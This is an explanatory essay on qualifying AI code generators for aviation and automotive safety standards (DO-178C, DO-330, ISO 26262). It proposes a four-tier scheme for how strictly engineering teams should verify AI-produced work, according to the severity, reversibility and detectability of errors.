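Suppose an AI tool writes the thrust reverser code and the safety assessment assigns that code to Level A. If engineers compare every line with the requirements and run their own tests to Level A coverage, the tool needs no qualification. If they put the code into the aircraft without reviewing it against the requirements, the tool meets criterion 1 and needs qualification at TQL-1. The Forum for Aeronautical Software gives nearly the same example, but with a conventional generator that turns diagrams into code.

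| | Full independent check | No separate review of the code |
|---|---|---|
| How the team catches an "or" in place of "and" | Review, and a test with the wheels up and the lever pulled | It relies on the tool not to make the mistake |
| Aircraft, Level A | No qualification | TQL-1 |
| Evidence about the software | All 71 objectives, from the team's own reviews and tests | The same objectives, with the tool's qualification standing in for the missing review |
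| Evidence about the tool | None beyond a record of its use | 76 objectives, including how its developer specified, built and tested it |
| Road vehicle, safety-related code | TCL1: no qualification | TCL3 if nothing else would catch the error |

The total amount of evidence doesn't fall much when a team stops checking all the code, because it has to replace most of the missing evidence about the code with evidence about the tool. Qualifying a tool is worthwhile if the team uses it often enough to justify the initial work, much as Meta approves a codemod once and then accepts its edits.

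DO-178C requires both testing and code review at Level A, so a team that tested the code but skipped the review would still need to qualify the generator. A generator whose output goes unchecked would need TQL-1 at Level A but only TQL-4 at Level D. At Level E it would need no qualification, because there are no objectives for the tool to replace.

If the team fully checks the code, it can use any model and switch whenever a better one appears. The model can then save time only on writing the code, as with the route planning at JPL.

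### Why language models are hard to qualify

A conventional code generator follows fixed rules, so the same diagram produces the same code each time, whereas a language model may produce different code for the same request. Engineers can reduce this variation by fixing the model's version and settings, but a small change in the wording of a requirement may still lead to quite different code. A successful test of one request is therefore weaker evidence about the next request than it would be with a conventional generator.

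It is also hard to specify what a language model should do. DO-330 requires a tool's operational requirements to be complete, accurate, verifiable and consistent (Forum for Aeronautical Software, 2020). For a conventional code generator, the requirements can state which code each symbol in a diagram should produce. Engineers want an AI tool to turn any written requirement into correct code, but nobody could verify that it does so for every possible requirement.

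A team can narrow the job it gives an AI tool. Pothon notes that a tool's operational requirements need to cover only the functions its user relies on, so a team could specify a tool that only turns a table of speed limits into range checks. But from TQL-4 upwards, the tool's developer must describe everything the tool can do, which is hardly possible for a general-purpose model. An ordinary program would also do a job this narrow and be much easier to qualify.

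When a qualified tool or its operating environment changes, the FAA's circular calls for analysing the impact, and the tool may need to be verified or qualified again. A compiler's developer can usually list the functions that changed, but retraining a language model can affect its behaviour on any task, so engineers can't safely retest only some tasks. In *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lu, Isaku and colleagues (2025) warn that requalifying each version would be slow and expensive for models that change so fast.

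New versions of conventional tools can also come out faster than teams can requalify them. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) raise this problem in *ESBMC* for a program that searches code for errors by mathematical proof. If requalification takes six months and a new version comes out every three, the qualified version will always be at least two releases old. A team can keep using it as long as the supplier still offers it.

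### Checking a complex tool with a simple one

An easier approach is to leave the complex tool unqualified and qualify a simple one that checks its output. *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017) studies this for programs that prove properties of aircraft software. Such a program can write out its proof as a certificate, and a much smaller checker can confirm each step, so the engineers have to trust only the checker.

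The same division of labour works for some AI output. Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)*, asked five chatbots for code that fully complied with MISRA C++, a set of programming rules for critical systems. A conventional analyser found between 13 and 67 violations in each program. An analyser can check code from today's much better models in the same way, but it can't determine whether the code does the right job.

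In *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, Tan (2026) applies this idea to physical design. Tan divides a project into small units of work and decides for each one whether AI should take part, which checks its output must pass and what happens if it fails. A trial on part of an aircraft wing's main beam had 17 such units. An AI tool wrote the program that drew the part, and conventional software did the structural calculations. The program passed all 23 automatic checks on the first attempt.

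The calculated stresses were low enough, but some results lacked enough evidence that the simulation had settled on a stable answer. Tan had fixed the criteria in advance, so those results did not pass automatically and went to an engineer for judgement. A team that set its criteria afterwards might easily have accepted the low numbers. The trial covered one design, and Tan ran it personally, so it shows that the method can work but not how often AI-written designs would pass. The 23 checks could also have missed a requirement.

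A second AI model is a poor substitute for the simple checker. Pothon explains that using two dissimilar tools isn't in itself an alternative to qualification, because the team must still work out what each tool replaces and whether it needs qualifying. Different models may also make similar errors. Kim and colleagues (2025), whom Tan cites, compared more than 350 language models and found that their errors were substantially correlated. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

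Aviation bodies are also working on standards for AI itself. EUROCAE and SAE, an engineering standards organisation, are jointly developing ED-324/ARP6983, a standard for developing machine-learning components for aviation. According to Tan, it was still a draft in October 2026. It covers machine learning that forms part of an aviation system, so even a final version may not settle how to qualify a language model that writes ordinary code. For now, a clear route under the existing rules for a team that wants to use such a model on regulated software is to verify everything it produces.

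### A four-tier table for an ordinary team

Most engineering teams don't work under DO-178C or ISO 26262 and couldn't afford to. They can still decide in advance how strictly to check each kind of work. The grid below assigns a tier from 1 to 4 by severity, reversibility and detectability.

| Worst plausible result of an error | The team would notice in time and could undo it | The team might not notice in time, or could not undo it |
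|---|---|---|
| A loss of up to $10,000 | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
| A loss of $10,000 to $1 million | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
| A loss above $1 million, or a minor injury | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |
| A death, a serious injury or the end of the business | Tier 4 | Tier 4 |

New text on a staff page falls into Tier 1. A script that calculates monthly costs falls into Tier 2 if nobody would notice a wrong total. Checkout code for a large shop falls into Tier 3, because a failure could cost millions but the team would see it immediately and could restore the old version. Deleting a database worth $200,000 is also Tier 3, but archiving it for a year first would lower it to Tier 2. The floor beam is always Tier 4.

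| Tier | Check | Who does it | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automated tests or a quick comparison with the request, plus a full check of a random sample | The person who used the tool | The output and the tool's version |
| 2 | A comparison with something the tool did not produce, such as a source, a known result or a test with unusual inputs | The person who used the tool | The Tier 1 records, plus the test or calculation and its result |
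| 3 | Tests, and a review against a list of requirements that the reviewer wrote before reading the output | A second person who did not use the tool on this job | The Tier 2 records, plus the list, the reviewer's name and any open questions |
| 4 | A separate calculation, or separate tests and a simulation, from the original drawings or requirements | A qualified engineer who took no part in the work and has not seen the tool's answer | The Tier 3 records, plus all assumptions, any disagreement and how the engineers settled it, and the responsible engineer's signature |

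Before opening the tool's page, the second engineer would take the beam's span, supports and load from the drawings, work out the moment of 90 kilonewton-metres and check the sag. For connections that share a template, she could give the template one Tier 4 check and then confirm that it suits each location.

Sorting work this way can save time while giving dangerous work more attention. Suppose a team receives 100 outputs a week and assigns them as follows.

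| Tier | Outputs | Time for each check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 1 minute | 1.2 hours |
| 2 | 20 | 8 minutes | 2.7 hours |
| 3 | 8 | 1 hour | 8 hours |
| 4 | 2 | 20 hours | 40 hours |

The total is about 52 hours. Checking every output for one hour would take 100 hours, and the two most dangerous outputs would get one hour each instead of 20.

### What the table borrows from the standards

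The grid takes severity as its starting point from DO-178C, along with the rule that the author may not verify the most serious work. Like the ISO 26262 table, it combines the possible harm with the chance of catching an error. But ISO 26262 covers catching a tool's error during development, while the grid also counts errors that a team would notice after release, for example by watching a new version that only a few customers have. The grid also weighs reversibility separately, which owes more to how Meta releases code than to either standard.

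The four tiers, the dollar amounts and the times are illustrative. The $10,000 boundary is a little above the loss at which the earlier $150 check pays for itself, and the $1 million boundary is just a round number. A team with worse tools or cheaper checks should set both lower. Nobody has tested whether this table reduces errors, so a team that adopts it should plant some known errors in each tier and count how many go undetected.

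Some offices will need to adapt the grid. Nearly all of a structural engineer's work could injure somebody, so most of it would be in Tier 4 and the tiers would be of little help. A structural engineering office could instead judge each part by what would happen if only that part failed. A column that holds up ten floors would stay in Tier 4, while a ceiling panel that would cause at most a minor injury could go in Tier 3.

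Someone other than the tool's user should assign the tier, preferably before the tool starts work. An engineer with a finished design and a deadline has a reason to underrate the consequences of a failure. DO-178C keeps this decision separate by leaving the software level to the safety assessment.

The principle behind tool qualification also applies to AI reviewers. A team can add an AI reviewer at any tier, but in Tiers 3 and 4 it shouldn't replace the second person without evidence of which errors it catches. In Tiers 1 and 2, a good record on the same kind of task can justify a lighter check until the tool changes.
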